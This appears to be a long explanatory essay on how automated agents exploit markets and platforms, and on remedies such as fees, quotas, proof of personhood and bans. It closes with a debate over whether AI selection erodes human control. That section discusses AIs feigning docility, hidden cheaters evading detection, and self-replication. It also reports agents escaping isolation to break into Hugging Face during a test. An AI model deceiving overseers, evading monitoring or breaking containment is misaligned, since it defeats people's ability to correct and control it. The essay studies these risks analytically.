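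Citadel Securities makes its money in markets that mostly trade continuously, so it has an interest in defending continuous trading. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also published Citadel's analysis, in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* The academic study had public funding, but Budish, who proposed the auctions, commented on a draft.

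The academic study's measure is closer to what investors pay, and its comparison is more careful. Eibelshäuser and Smetak also cite a separate study of Taiwan, by Riccò and Wang, that found lower spreads under auctions. The switch therefore probably made immediate trading slightly more expensive in busy shares. Even Citadel Securities' higher estimate of savings is only about NT$2 on the investor's NT$100,000.

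### Who has a reason to change the rules

A consulate earns nothing from the race for its appointments, so it has little reason to keep the race going. A lottery would also let the consulate count how many people want appointments. Under first come, first served, people who find no open slot leave no record, so the consulate can't tell how many more slots it needs.

A stock exchange has more to lose from frequent auctions. It charges fees on trading, so it can benefit from a rise in volume even if investors pay more. It also sells faster data feeds and space for traders' computers next to its own, and frequent auctions would make both less valuable.

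Some exchanges have added auctions without giving up continuous trading. In 2021, US regulators allowed Cboe, an exchange operator, to run them on one of its smaller stock exchanges. In Europe, such auctions handled about 1.5% of trading in January 2019, and Cboe ran roughly 70% of that. The auctions' share may have changed a great deal since. Eibelshäuser and Smetak describe research by Ibikunle and Zhang, which found that more trading in British shares moved to these auctions when latency arbitrage increased. Some slower traders may therefore use them for protection. But fast firms can still compete on speed wherever continuous trading remains available.

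A regulator could require every exchange to switch to auctions at once, but Indriawan and colleagues advise caution because market makers' other costs might rise. Jagannathan, a finance professor at Northwestern University, calls for carefully designed experiments to find out why auctions haven't caught on. A regulator could move a random half of the busiest shares to one-second auctions for six months and leave the rest as they are. A pandemic or a market crash would then affect both halves alike. The regulator could announce beforehand which measure of trading costs it would use, so that nobody could choose the most favorable one afterwards.

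## Fees, quotas, identity checks and labels

Batches and lotteries remove the reward for speed, but they don't stop an operator from sending ten thousand requests. To address that, platforms can charge for each action, limit each account, check that every account belongs to a different person, label automated work, refuse to pay for it, or ban it. Each measure removes a particular advantage, and the wrong one can drive people out while the programs stay.

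### Charging for each action

In the royalty example, a generated song cost 5 cents to make and earned 29 cents, a margin of 24 cents. If the streaming service charged 25 cents for each upload, operators would lose about a cent on the average song. A musician whose song earned $97 would pay the same 25 cents, about a quarter of 1%. Operators would still make no profit on the average song if their competitors left. If all other generated songs disappeared and each play paid a full dollar again, a song with 0.3 plays would earn 30 cents, just enough to cover its cost and the fee.

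The fee wouldn't stop operators who use fake listeners. Ten undetected fake plays raised a generated song's income to about $5, so the fee would have to be nearly $5 to deter that fraud, or a tenth of what a human song would then earn.

An upload fee works because a generated song earns much less than a human one. A fee on attempts to buy scarce tickets would have the opposite effect, because each automated attempt is worth more than a person's. Suppose a $50 ticket resells for $200, and a reseller's program succeeds in one attempt out of five. Each attempt is then worth $30 on average. A fan who values the ticket at $120 would gain $70 from getting it, but she succeeds only once in a hundred attempts by hand, so each attempt is worth 70 cents. A fee of $1 per attempt would drive her out, while the reseller would still make an average of $29 per attempt.

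A refundable deposit can be fairer where most of the harm comes from bad submissions. The AI scan described earlier produced findings for about 9 cents each, and each finding cost about $36 to check. A software project could ask for $36 with each report and return it if the problem was real. Careless reporting would become expensive, but a student would also need $36 to report a flaw and would lose the money if she had made an honest mistake.

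### Message fees in Canada and Oslo

On 1 April 2012, Canada's stock-market regulator began charging about 0.02 Canadian cents for every message traders sent, including orders they later cancelled. It had previously charged only for trading volume. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April and found that messages fell by about 30%.

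Most messages came from 94 of the roughly 3,500 trader accounts, and these accounts did much of the market making. About three quarters of their trading was at prices they had posted for others to accept. After the fee began, traders updated their prices less often, so more prices went stale, and spreads widened by 9%.

After the fee, small investors still paid about the same spread when they accepted someone else's price. But nearly half their trading was at prices they had posted themselves, and they lost more on those trades. Measured against closing prices, their average loss on all trades rose from $3.90 to $6.40 per $10,000 traded. Large institutions did better when they accepted posted prices. So the fee, which mainly targeted fast programs, seems to have hurt small investors.

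The study had no similar market without the fee to compare against, so other events in April may explain some of these changes. The fall in messages is better established, since *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) also found that messages from high-frequency traders fell by about 20%.

It is surprising that such a small fee had any effect. The average account in the group of 94 sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. But the price depended on how many messages everyone sent that month, so traders didn't know it in advance. Malinova and colleagues believe this uncertainty made them cut back. A platform that wants a proportionate response should therefore publish its fee beforehand.

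From September 2012, the Oslo Stock Exchange charged traders 0.05 kroner for each message beyond 70 per completed order in a month. It tried to spare useful orders by not counting messages if the order stayed in place for more than a second, or if a change improved the price or quantity on offer. A trader with 10,000 counted messages and 100 completed orders was 3,000 over the limit and owed 150 kroner.

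Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, compared shares the fee was likely to affect with other shares and found no significant change in spreads or in the quantity on offer. They contrast this with Italy, where a fee without such exemptions came with a 15% rise in spreads. They also report that in Canada, a later version of Malinova and colleagues' study did find higher costs for small investors.

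The exemptions may explain why Oslo did better, but the fee may have changed very little there. Traders who had sent more than 50 messages per trade in a share in May cut that ratio by 36% on average by September. For some of them, the ratio would have fallen anyway, because an unusually high month is usually followed by a more ordinary one. In the comparison between shares, the fall in messages per trade was small enough to be due to chance.

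### Polymarket's fee on taking prices

In January 2026, Polymarket introduced a fee on its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets, where people bet on whether a price will rise or fall. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the fee was meant to neutralise latency arbitrage. Only takers, the traders who accept a price someone else has posted, pay it. Polymarket later extended the fee to sports, politics and other subjects.

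*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the formula:

fee per share = rate × price × (1 − price)

*Measuring Trade Direction in a Prediction Market* (2026) reports fee rates from 0.03 for sports to 0.07 for cryptocurrency. At the higher rate, the fee on a 50-cent share is 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.75 cents. A program that buys the share just after news has raised its value to 51 cents loses 0.75 cents after the fee. If the news has raised the value to 55 cents, the program still makes 3.25 cents. The fee therefore removes small gains from speed but not large ones. Someone who buys $100 of the same 50-cent shares for fun pays $3.50 in fees.

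Bots kept trading after the taker fee began. *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* (Armani, 2026) classified takers by how often they traded between mid-February and mid-March. Bots accounted for 62% of the volume in 15-minute markets and 55% in the newer 5-minute ones, while casual and regular traders accounted for 4% to 5%. The paper gives no figures from before January, so the bots' share may still have fallen.

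There is little reason to expect a trading fee to favour people. 0xinsider's totals, described earlier, imply that automated accounts made 69 cents per $100 traded and human accounts 66 cents. In *Polymarket Fee Rollout*, Pine Analytics puts the average fee for traders who accept posted prices at about 76 cents per $100, which would exceed either group's average profit. Traders who post prices avoid the fee, and Polymarket gives them 20% to 25% of the fees it collects. A program can update its prices all day, so it is better placed than a person to benefit from this arrangement.

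The fee reached different subjects in different months, and Qin and Yang (2026) used this in *Polymarket-v1 Database* to estimate its effects. They estimate that it widened spreads by about 0.8 cents on a share that pays a dollar, which is large compared with the median spread of about 0.7 cents in 2025. They also found slightly less *wash trading*, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Trading became more one-sided, which they interpret as casual traders leaving and better-informed ones staying.

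The evidence that casual traders left is weak, because trading was already changing before the fee began. Qin and Yang also warn that their method probably overstates how precise the estimates are. The main results exclude the fast markets that the fee originally targeted, although a separate estimate for those markets shows an even larger shift towards one-sided trading. If the fee did make casual traders leave, it drove out some of the people it might have protected.

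### Why a limit per account isn't enough

A quota limits volume directly, but only per account. If a music service accepts ten songs a month from each account, an operator with a thousand accounts can still upload ten thousand a month.

Ticket sellers have dealt for years with buyers who use many accounts to get around purchase limits. In August 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a single Taylor Swift concert. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, below Ticketmaster's limit of six, so checking each account separately could have found nothing wrong.

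Platforms therefore also need to limit how many accounts each person can have. Requiring an email address or phone number doesn't do this, because one person can obtain many of them. Puzzle tests that ask visitors to prove they are human no longer reliably separate people from programs, and they waste people's time.

### Proof of personhood

*Proof of personhood* is a credential showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without revealing who they are. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to use it to link what that person does on different services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

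Suppose a fan wants to buy concert tickets:

1. She shows an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person who doesn't already have its credential. She might use a passport, a tax number or a scan of her body.
2. The issuer puts the credential on her phone.
3. Her phone sends the ticket seller a *zero-knowledge proof*, a piece of cryptography that shows she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
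4. The seller receives a code that is the same whenever she returns, so it can hold her to four tickets. A music service would receive a different code, and the two companies couldn't match them.

A single issuer would have a lot of power over who could take part online, so Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential. With five issuers, our fan could buy 20 tickets instead of four, but still not thousands.

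Proof of personhood, like a name check at a consulate, removes the advantage of having many accounts but not the advantage of speed. The credential doesn't show that a person is doing the clicking, because someone could verify their account and then let a program use it.

A limit per credential would help most where every account gets an equal say. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 US public consultation on internet rules, in which bots sent the communications regulator nearly 18 million comments. With a limit of one comment per credential, an operator would have needed nearly 18 million people to send that many.

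### Who has one

The largest such system is World ID, best known for scanning people's irises with a metal orb. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the company behind it. Fortune (2025) reported about 13 million verified people in June 2025. By April 2026, about 17.9 million people had signed up, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Those figures are about 0.2% of the world's population and fewer than 1 in 300 North Americans.

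World now lets each business choose which of three levels of checking to require: a selfie, a government identity document or an iris scan. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can increasingly defeat checks based on a person's appearance, so a selfie may be poor evidence that two accounts belong to different people.

Tinder uses World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile, and Zoom plans to use it against impersonation on video calls. World also has a tool that lets performers set aside tickets for verified people. World announced on Business Wire that the band Thirty Seconds to Mars will use the tool for some of the tickets on its 2027 tour. So few people are enrolled in World ID that selling every ticket this way would exclude almost all of the band's fans.

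### When operators rent people

An operator who can't fake an identity can pay for a real one. That is worthwhile when

profit per identity > rent per identity

In the concert data from 2007, resellers made an average profit of $136 on each fixed-price ticket. At four tickets per person, one identity would be worth $544 to a reseller, and many people would lend theirs for $50. When performers auctioned the tickets, the average profit fell to $6, so an identity would be worth only $24 and a reseller who paid $50 for it would lose money. Identity checks therefore work best alongside rules that reduce the profit from each action or stop people from passing on what they win.

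This has already happened on Idena, a blockchain that gave each verified person equal rewards and an equal vote. Every one to three weeks, everyone had to solve a set of puzzles at the same moment, so that nobody could easily maintain several accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that the puzzles kept programs out between 2019 and 2022, but operators paid people to solve them and hand over control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and distributed about 48% of the rewards.

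Rewards of only $2 to $14 for about half an hour's work attracted these operators. Two of the three authors hold Idena's currency, and one of them founded the project, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

To deter people from selling their accounts, Idena locked a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw this money after the sale, which would cancel the account. Idena also made people prove again every few weeks that they were human, much as Adler and colleagues recommend. These rules discouraged outright sales but not renting, because a person who rents out an account is still available to solve the next set of puzzles.

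World may face the same problem. *SoK* (2023), a review of online identity systems, notes that nothing prevents someone from obtaining a credential and selling it, and cites reports of a black market in World credentials. Biometric Update reports that World has also paid people in its own cryptocurrency to enrol. These payments probably attract some people who would rent out their identity for a similar sum.

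### Privacy and exclusion

A well-designed credential reveals less than a photograph of a passport, which many sites now ask for. It could also help people who can't use online services because they have no digital identity, a group that Adler and colleagues put at 3.3 billion. But a credential based on official identity documents would exclude the about 850 million people who have none.

People also have to trust the issuer. Regulators in Bavaria, Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and Spain have investigated World, and some have fined it or told it to delete data, according to the IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals. Fortune also reports bans in Spain and Hong Kong. The company says it doesn't store biometric data and that verification stays on the user's phone. A National Defense University article warns that an authoritarian government could use such a system to track people,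 and that hostile states could try to break into it.

Even a perfectly private credential can discourage people from speaking if they don't believe it is private. A government could also stop its critics from getting one. Unfair bans become more serious too, because the banned person can't come back with a new account. Adler and colleagues suggest that platforms are less likely to exclude people if they require the credential only for extra features.

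### Labels and loss of payment

A label removes an advantage only if people, or the platform's ranking system, treat labelled work differently, and people do seem to. In experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe it or want to share it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It also applied to true headlines and to headlines written by people, so a mistaken label would hurt an honest writer.

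Labels that rely on people to disclose automation honestly fail when honesty puts them at a disadvantage, as curl found with its bug reports. A platform can use a detector instead, as Deezer does for music, but it will mislabel some human work.

The European Union's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious. It also requires companies to add hidden marks to AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but EU lawmakers negotiated a few extra months for existing systems to add the marks. The marks could make labelling cheaper and more accurate, but they would do little about a program that books appointments, because it doesn't talk to anyone or publish anything.

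Refusing to pay affects operators more directly, but only if most of their buyers refuse. This may be why Deezer's measures didn't stop the rise in generated uploads. Suppose a song costs 5 cents to make and earns 3 cents on each of ten services. If one service stops paying, the song still earns 27 cents, so the operator has no reason to stop making songs or even to stop sending them to that service.

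### Bans

Digg, a site where users vote for the links they like, reopened to the public in January 2026 and shut down that version in March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but that this wasn't enough. Digg couldn't rank links without votes it could trust. It also blamed the difficulty of drawing people away from established rivals, so bots may not be the only reason it failed.

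New sites are especially vulnerable to fake accounts because they have few real users. Ten thousand fake accounts cost their operator the same on a small site as on a large one, but they make up half the accounts on a site with ten thousand real users and 0.01% on a site with a hundred million.

Laws can add penalties that a platform can't impose. The US BOTS Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around a ticket seller's purchase limits or security measures, or to knowingly sell tickets obtained that way. The FTC brought its first cases under the act in 2021, against three New York brokers, who paid $3.7 million. It brought no more until after the president ordered it in March 2025 to enforce the law rigorously.

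The FTC alleged that Key Investment Group bought nearly 380,000 tickets in a little over a year for about $57 million and resold some of them for $64 million. A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, partly for allegedly letting brokers exceed Ticketmaster's ticket limits. Their complaint describes an internal review that found five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. The companies dispute the claims.

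Suing the ticket seller could matter more than suing brokers one at a time, because Ticketmaster's resale fees may give it a reason not to enforce its ticket limits. Ticketmaster can also see which accounts share a payment card or an address, while a regulator has to investigate to find out. Neither lawsuit shows that the law reduces automated buying, which would require comparing how many tickets brokers obtained before and after enforcement increased.

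### Separate terms for declared agents

A ban also removes agents that help people, such as one that fills in forms for someone who can't. A platform could instead admit agents that identify themselves, and give them their own fees, quotas and share of places. For example, a consulate might let such an agent enter its lottery on behalf of a named applicant, but accept only one entry per applicant, whoever submits it.

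Some of the systems needed for these rules already exist. Okta and Vercel, which sell login and web-hosting services, are working with World on ways to check that a real person approved an agent's action. Polymarket accepts trades from 231 registered outside tools, including trading bots. Canada's message fee included exemptions for registered market makers, another way to offer better terms to programs that provide a service.

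Operators will declare their agents only if it pays better than hiding them. Suppose a hidden agent makes $10 a day, but on a day when the platform catches it, it makes nothing and the operator loses accounts worth $30. With a 20% chance of getting caught, hiding is worth 0.8 × $10 − 0.2 × $30, or $2 a day. If a declared agent also makes $10 and the platform charges a $7 fee, declaring is worth $3, so the operator declares it. If the chance of getting caught falls to 10%, hiding is worth $6 and the operator stops declaring. The platform must then cut its fee below $4 or get better at finding hidden agents.

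Separate terms for declared agents also don't settle what share should go to people. If declared agents can take 90% of the tickets, they don't have to pose as people, but people are no better off. The platform could reserve most tickets for people with a credential and let agents compete for the rest.

| Tool | Advantage it removes | Main way round it | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per action | Profit from huge numbers of low-value actions | Earning more from each action, for example through fraud | Everyone pays, and people leave first where their actions are worth less |
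| Fee on excess messages | Free orders that traders cancel almost at once | Trading elsewhere or staying just under the limit | Worse prices if useful orders also count |
| Limit per account | Volume from one account | Opening more accounts | Very active people reach the limit |
| Proof of personhood | Volume from many accounts | Renting real people's identities | Less privacy, and exclusion of those who can't or won't enrol |
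| Label | Passing automated work off as human | Not declaring it | Honest work loses trust if the label is wrong |
| Loss of payment | Income from one platform | Earning money on other platforms | People lose income if a detector is wrong |
| Ban or bot law | Access to the platform | Returning under another name | Unfair bans, and the loss of helpful agents |
| Separate terms for declared agents | Unlimited access on the same terms as people | Posing as a person | Fewer places for people if agents' share is too large |

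## Projecting further: does selection lead to loss of human control?

The rules in the last three sections work only if somebody can impose them. A consulate can change its booking system, and an operator can switch off a program that loses money. Some researchers think the competition now filling markets with programs could eventually take away people's ability to impose such rules.

The best-known argument for this comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reasons roughly as follows:

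1. AI systems vary, some succeed more than others, and developers copy the successful ones.
2. Competition pushes companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to the most effective systems.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish traits, such as deceiving people or being hard to switch off.
4. Capable AI systems will therefore come to act against human interests, and people may not be able to stop them.

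He considers this outcome likely rather than certain, and each step can fail separately.

### Are AI systems under natural selection?

The first step in the argument is that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, which few people dispute. Companies adapt their old models, imitate their rivals' models and reuse training data, so even a model trained from scratch resembles earlier ones.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that these conditions are only a minimum. Dog breeding meets them too. We can infer from the conditions that a population will change, but not what it will change into.

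Boudry and Friederich use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development differs from evolution in the wild in at least two of these respects. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, while most animals inherit only from their parents. Also, people choose which changes to try and which systems to keep, with some understanding of the result. Boudry and Friederich think this second difference matters most.

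Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because it could go through thousands of generations in a short time. The speed also depends on how improvements spread. In the model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), natural selection alone can be extremely slow if the best-adapted type starts out rare. Change is faster if systems pass on what they have learned, and faster still if they also design their own variants, provided they learn well enough.

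Boudry and Friederich point out that a system that designs its successors is no longer under blind selection, so they see no reason to expect this process to produce selfishness. People could still lose control of such a system, but natural selection might not be the cause.

### Does competition force people to delegate?

Hendrycks illustrates the second step with a company whose AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed instructions. The managers stop checking its work, then start asking for new campaigns without giving details. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps checking everything has higher costs and falls behind.

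Whether a company gains by dropping the checks depends on how much of the cost of a mistake it bears, whatever the AI's motives. Suppose the checks cost $10 a month and prevent a failure that would otherwise happen once in a hundred months and do $5,000 of damage. The checks are then worth $50 a month to society. If the company would bear only $500 of the damage, they are worth $5 a month to the company, so it drops them. It would keep them if a court would make it pay for all the damage.

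Hendrycks points out that AI developers have already given up some safety for performance. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they understand much less about how today's systems reach their answers.

Boudry and Friederich counter that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite commercial competition. Passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous, and regulators and courts punish carelessness. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

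They also acknowledge two ways in which AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI can cause harm in very different settings. Engineers also understand reactors far better than they understand AI models. A third difference is that plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer may never learn that an AI adviser misled her, and competition can only reward safety that customers, regulators or courts can observe.

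### Do selfish traits win?

Much of the third step depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses it for behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. He says an AI is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, also counts it as selfish when AIs help people build more intelligent but less understandable systems.

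By this definition, the program that takes consulate appointments is already selfish. But it does exactly what its operator wants and stops when he switches it off. Evidence that a program harms outsiders on its operator's behalf isn't evidence that it would resist the operator.

Hendrycks gives reasons to expect resistance to human control. An AI built so tightly into a company's daily work that it is hard to remove will probably last longer than one that is easy to switch off. He also argues that an AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" will usually outperform one told "never break the law", because it has more options.

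The second argument is correct only if breaking the law sometimes pays. Suppose breaking the law would earn an AI an extra $100, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If the fine is $500, the less scrupulous AI gains $50 on average. If the fine is $2,000, it would lose $100 on average, so it obeys the law and has no advantage. The scrupulous AI could even do better if customers who are liable for its actions prefer to hire it.

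Boudry and Friederich's main reply is that people can select for docility. Dogs compete fiercely to reproduce, in the sense that breeders choose some and reject others. Many breeds are gentle because breeders have often rejected aggressive dogs. In domestication, unlike evolution in the wild, people control reproduction, as AI companies do when they decide which models to develop and release.

Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because domestication gives breeders what they select for, which may be bad for everyone else. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select the AI that kills most effectively.

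An AI might also pretend to be docile because it understands what its developers are looking for. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it should explain. Natural selection could explain this selfishness only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because if training produced such motives in some other way, developers who judged systems by their behaviour could still miss them.

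Evolution can also produce cooperation. Animals help relatives and others who are likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects these mechanisms to make AI systems cooperate with each other but not with people, who would be unrelated to them and would eventually have little to offer. The essay *AI and evolution* objects that groups of altruists can outcompete groups of egoists if altruists can recognise one another and keep egoists out. That could explain why AI systems would treat other members of their group well. People would benefit only if including them made the group more successful, or if people still decided which groups got money and computers.

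### The 2026 debate: breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished two scenarios in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and people don't control which ones spread. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral systems, and both sides agree that the ecosystem scenario would be dangerous.

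They disagree about how secure the first one is. Farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which don't help the animals escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help AI do so. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers also warn that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics do for resistant bacteria. This doesn't require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has none, manipulates mammals.

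The share equation can show how control might work at first and then fail. Suppose a population contains 900 docile agents, 99 that cheat, and one that cheats and hides it well. Cheating raises an agent's growth factor from 1.0 to 1.1. In each period, developers catch and delete 20% of the ordinary cheats but only 5% of the hidden ones.

| Periods elapsed | Docile agents | Ordinary cheats (factor 0.88) | Hidden cheats (factor 1.045) |
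|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 99 | 1 |
| 50 | 900 | Fewer than 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 900 | 0 | 82 |
| 155 | 900 | 0 | 918 |

The developers' policy seems to work for the first 50 periods, as cheats fall from a tenth of the population to about a hundredth. But by period 155, hidden cheats outnumber docile agents. The developers have a long time to react, though, and the number of hidden cheats starts to fall once the developers can catch just over 9% of them each period. The outcome depends on whether detection improves faster than concealment.

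In a commentary published in *PNAS* in July 2026, Boudry argued that AI is still fully domesticated. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, discusses the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and keeps a collection of its variants. Müller and colleagues had described it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its variants reproduce largely according to their scores on programming tests that people chose. He also notes that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

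Müller and colleagues had also argued that nobody controls breeding when anyone can download a model, change it and pass it on. Boudry compares this with the thousands of independent farmers and breeders who domesticated crops and dogs. Breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes it less likely that one dangerous type will take over everywhere.

However, having many breeders makes it more likely that at least one will make a serious mistake. If each of 1,000 developers had a 0.1% chance per year of releasing an AI that copied itself out of control, the yearly chance of at least one release would be 63%. Unlike a badly bred dog, such a program could spread around the world in a day.

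In *Reply to Boudry*, published in the same journal, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that the possible harm is too serious to wait for scientific certainty. Developers can test only how a complex AI behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would find no failures 99% of the time, but a billion tasks in use would produce about a thousand disasters.

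The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability, but it removes one of the obstacles to an ecosystem.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that excessive caution can also kill people, for example by delaying vaccines. Breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because succeeding at it doesn't affect how many copies of the model will exist. In his view, today's systems want only what people have programmed into them, and they do nothing until they receive a request.

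An incident that same month, July 2026, makes this less reassuring. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents broke their limits while pursuing a task, so an AI doesn't need an evolved survival instinct to escape containment. But evolution would also require the agents to make copies that differed from one another and passed on whatever had helped them spread.

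Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He predicts a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Early humans wiped out many large animals, but those animals were far less intelligent than humans, whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs working for people. His prediction therefore depends on the defenders' AI systems remaining capable and obedient.

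Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing AI agents that replicate themselves. Müller and colleagues go further and want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Either policy requires regulators to know when a system has become able to evolve. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria that cover both the model and the whole system around it, since a model that can't copy itself might be part of a larger system that can.

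### Danger without selfishness

Some critics, including Ramsey and Tao in "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous" (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026), accept that evolving AI could be dangerous but reject Hendrycks's emphasis on selfishness.

The simulated market described earlier shows one way this could happen. Accuracy collapsed because short answers were cheaper and happened to be less accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the result resembles what Hendrycks calls selfish behaviour, although no agent was pursuing its own interests. They suspect that many other traits are linked in ways that are harder to predict. A company that selects for something harmless, such as low running costs, could therefore also get something harmful, and screening AI systems for selfish motives wouldn't prevent this.

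*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems won't want to dominate people, because such desires come from a history of competing for resources, and AI systems have no such history. It argues that chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme are a greater danger. Selection could also produce such chatbots, if people keep using the ones that agree with them.

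### Tyler Cowen's missing model

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion without a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen asked for a model with two features.

First, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Few people want a ruthless assistant, so selection might favour helpful ones. Second, people can use contracts that reward an AI for good results, as they do with employees whose effort they can't observe. If the AI maximises its average reward, such a contract can in theory work as well as perfect supervision. A risk-averse AI will do too little work, but usually still some. People can stop investing in an AI that does nothing useful.

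The second idea works only if people can measure the results and the AI wants something they can withhold. Today's trading programs receive no pay, and their operators replace the ones that perform badly.

Researchers have since started to build such models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) replaces the random mutations of biology with a directed search through a branching tree of possible programs. In Lo and Zhao's model, which includes something close to Cowen's first idea, being useful to people can give an AI lineage an advantage as long as the lineage depends on human support and people give that support to useful lineages.

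Both conditions can fail. AI lineages that need less human support may spread, and people may stop choosing carefully. Suppose it costs a customer $10 to find out which AI company is trustworthy, and her choice produces $50 of benefits shared equally among 1,000 people. She would check if she received the whole $50, but her share is only 5 cents, so she doesn't check, and neither does anyone else.

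Lo and Zhao also find that selection may preserve some helpful behaviour, but too little to prevent human decline as AI becomes abundant. Restrictions on which systems people may deploy can change how AI evolves, but once the restrictions end, selection again favours whatever reproduces fastest. Given these results, Cowen's first point isn't enough to justify optimism. But the results don't establish how likely the bad outcome is, because that depends on how much support real AI systems will need and how carefully real customers will choose.

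### Losing influence to obedient machines

People could also lose control even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse orders. If AI can do all this work, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

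Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If workers go on strike, it soon runs out of money. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and wage taxes only 10%, the government can ignore a strike for much longer. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil income, whose governments often depend less on their citizens' consent.

They also argue that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can pay for lobbying against rules that protect human workers, and AI-made media can change what voters want. People would normally use their votes to correct an economy that had stopped serving them, or their spending power to resist a bad government, but both could weaken at the same time.

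One objection is that people can own the machines. Shareholders and pensioners already receive income without working, so citizens who owned AI companies could remain rich and influential. This works best if ownership is widespread. If AI earned 90% of all income and a tenth of the population owned all the AI, everyone else would have to live on the remaining 10% or on what the owners chose to share. Owners also need courts and police to protect their property, and those institutions might stop depending on people too.

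Another objection is that people's legal rights don't depend on their being useful. Retired people can vote and receive government pensions. But they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire too. We don't know whether rights would remain secure if almost nobody's work were needed, because no modern country has been in that position.

A third objection is that production ultimately serves human demand, since an AI that buys shoes buys them for someone. But companies sell only to customers who can pay, so people who lost their income would also lose their influence over what companies make. Companies and armies also buy things, including more computers. In the theoretical model by Ely and Szentes described earlier, machines that made more machines eventually left nothing for people to consume.

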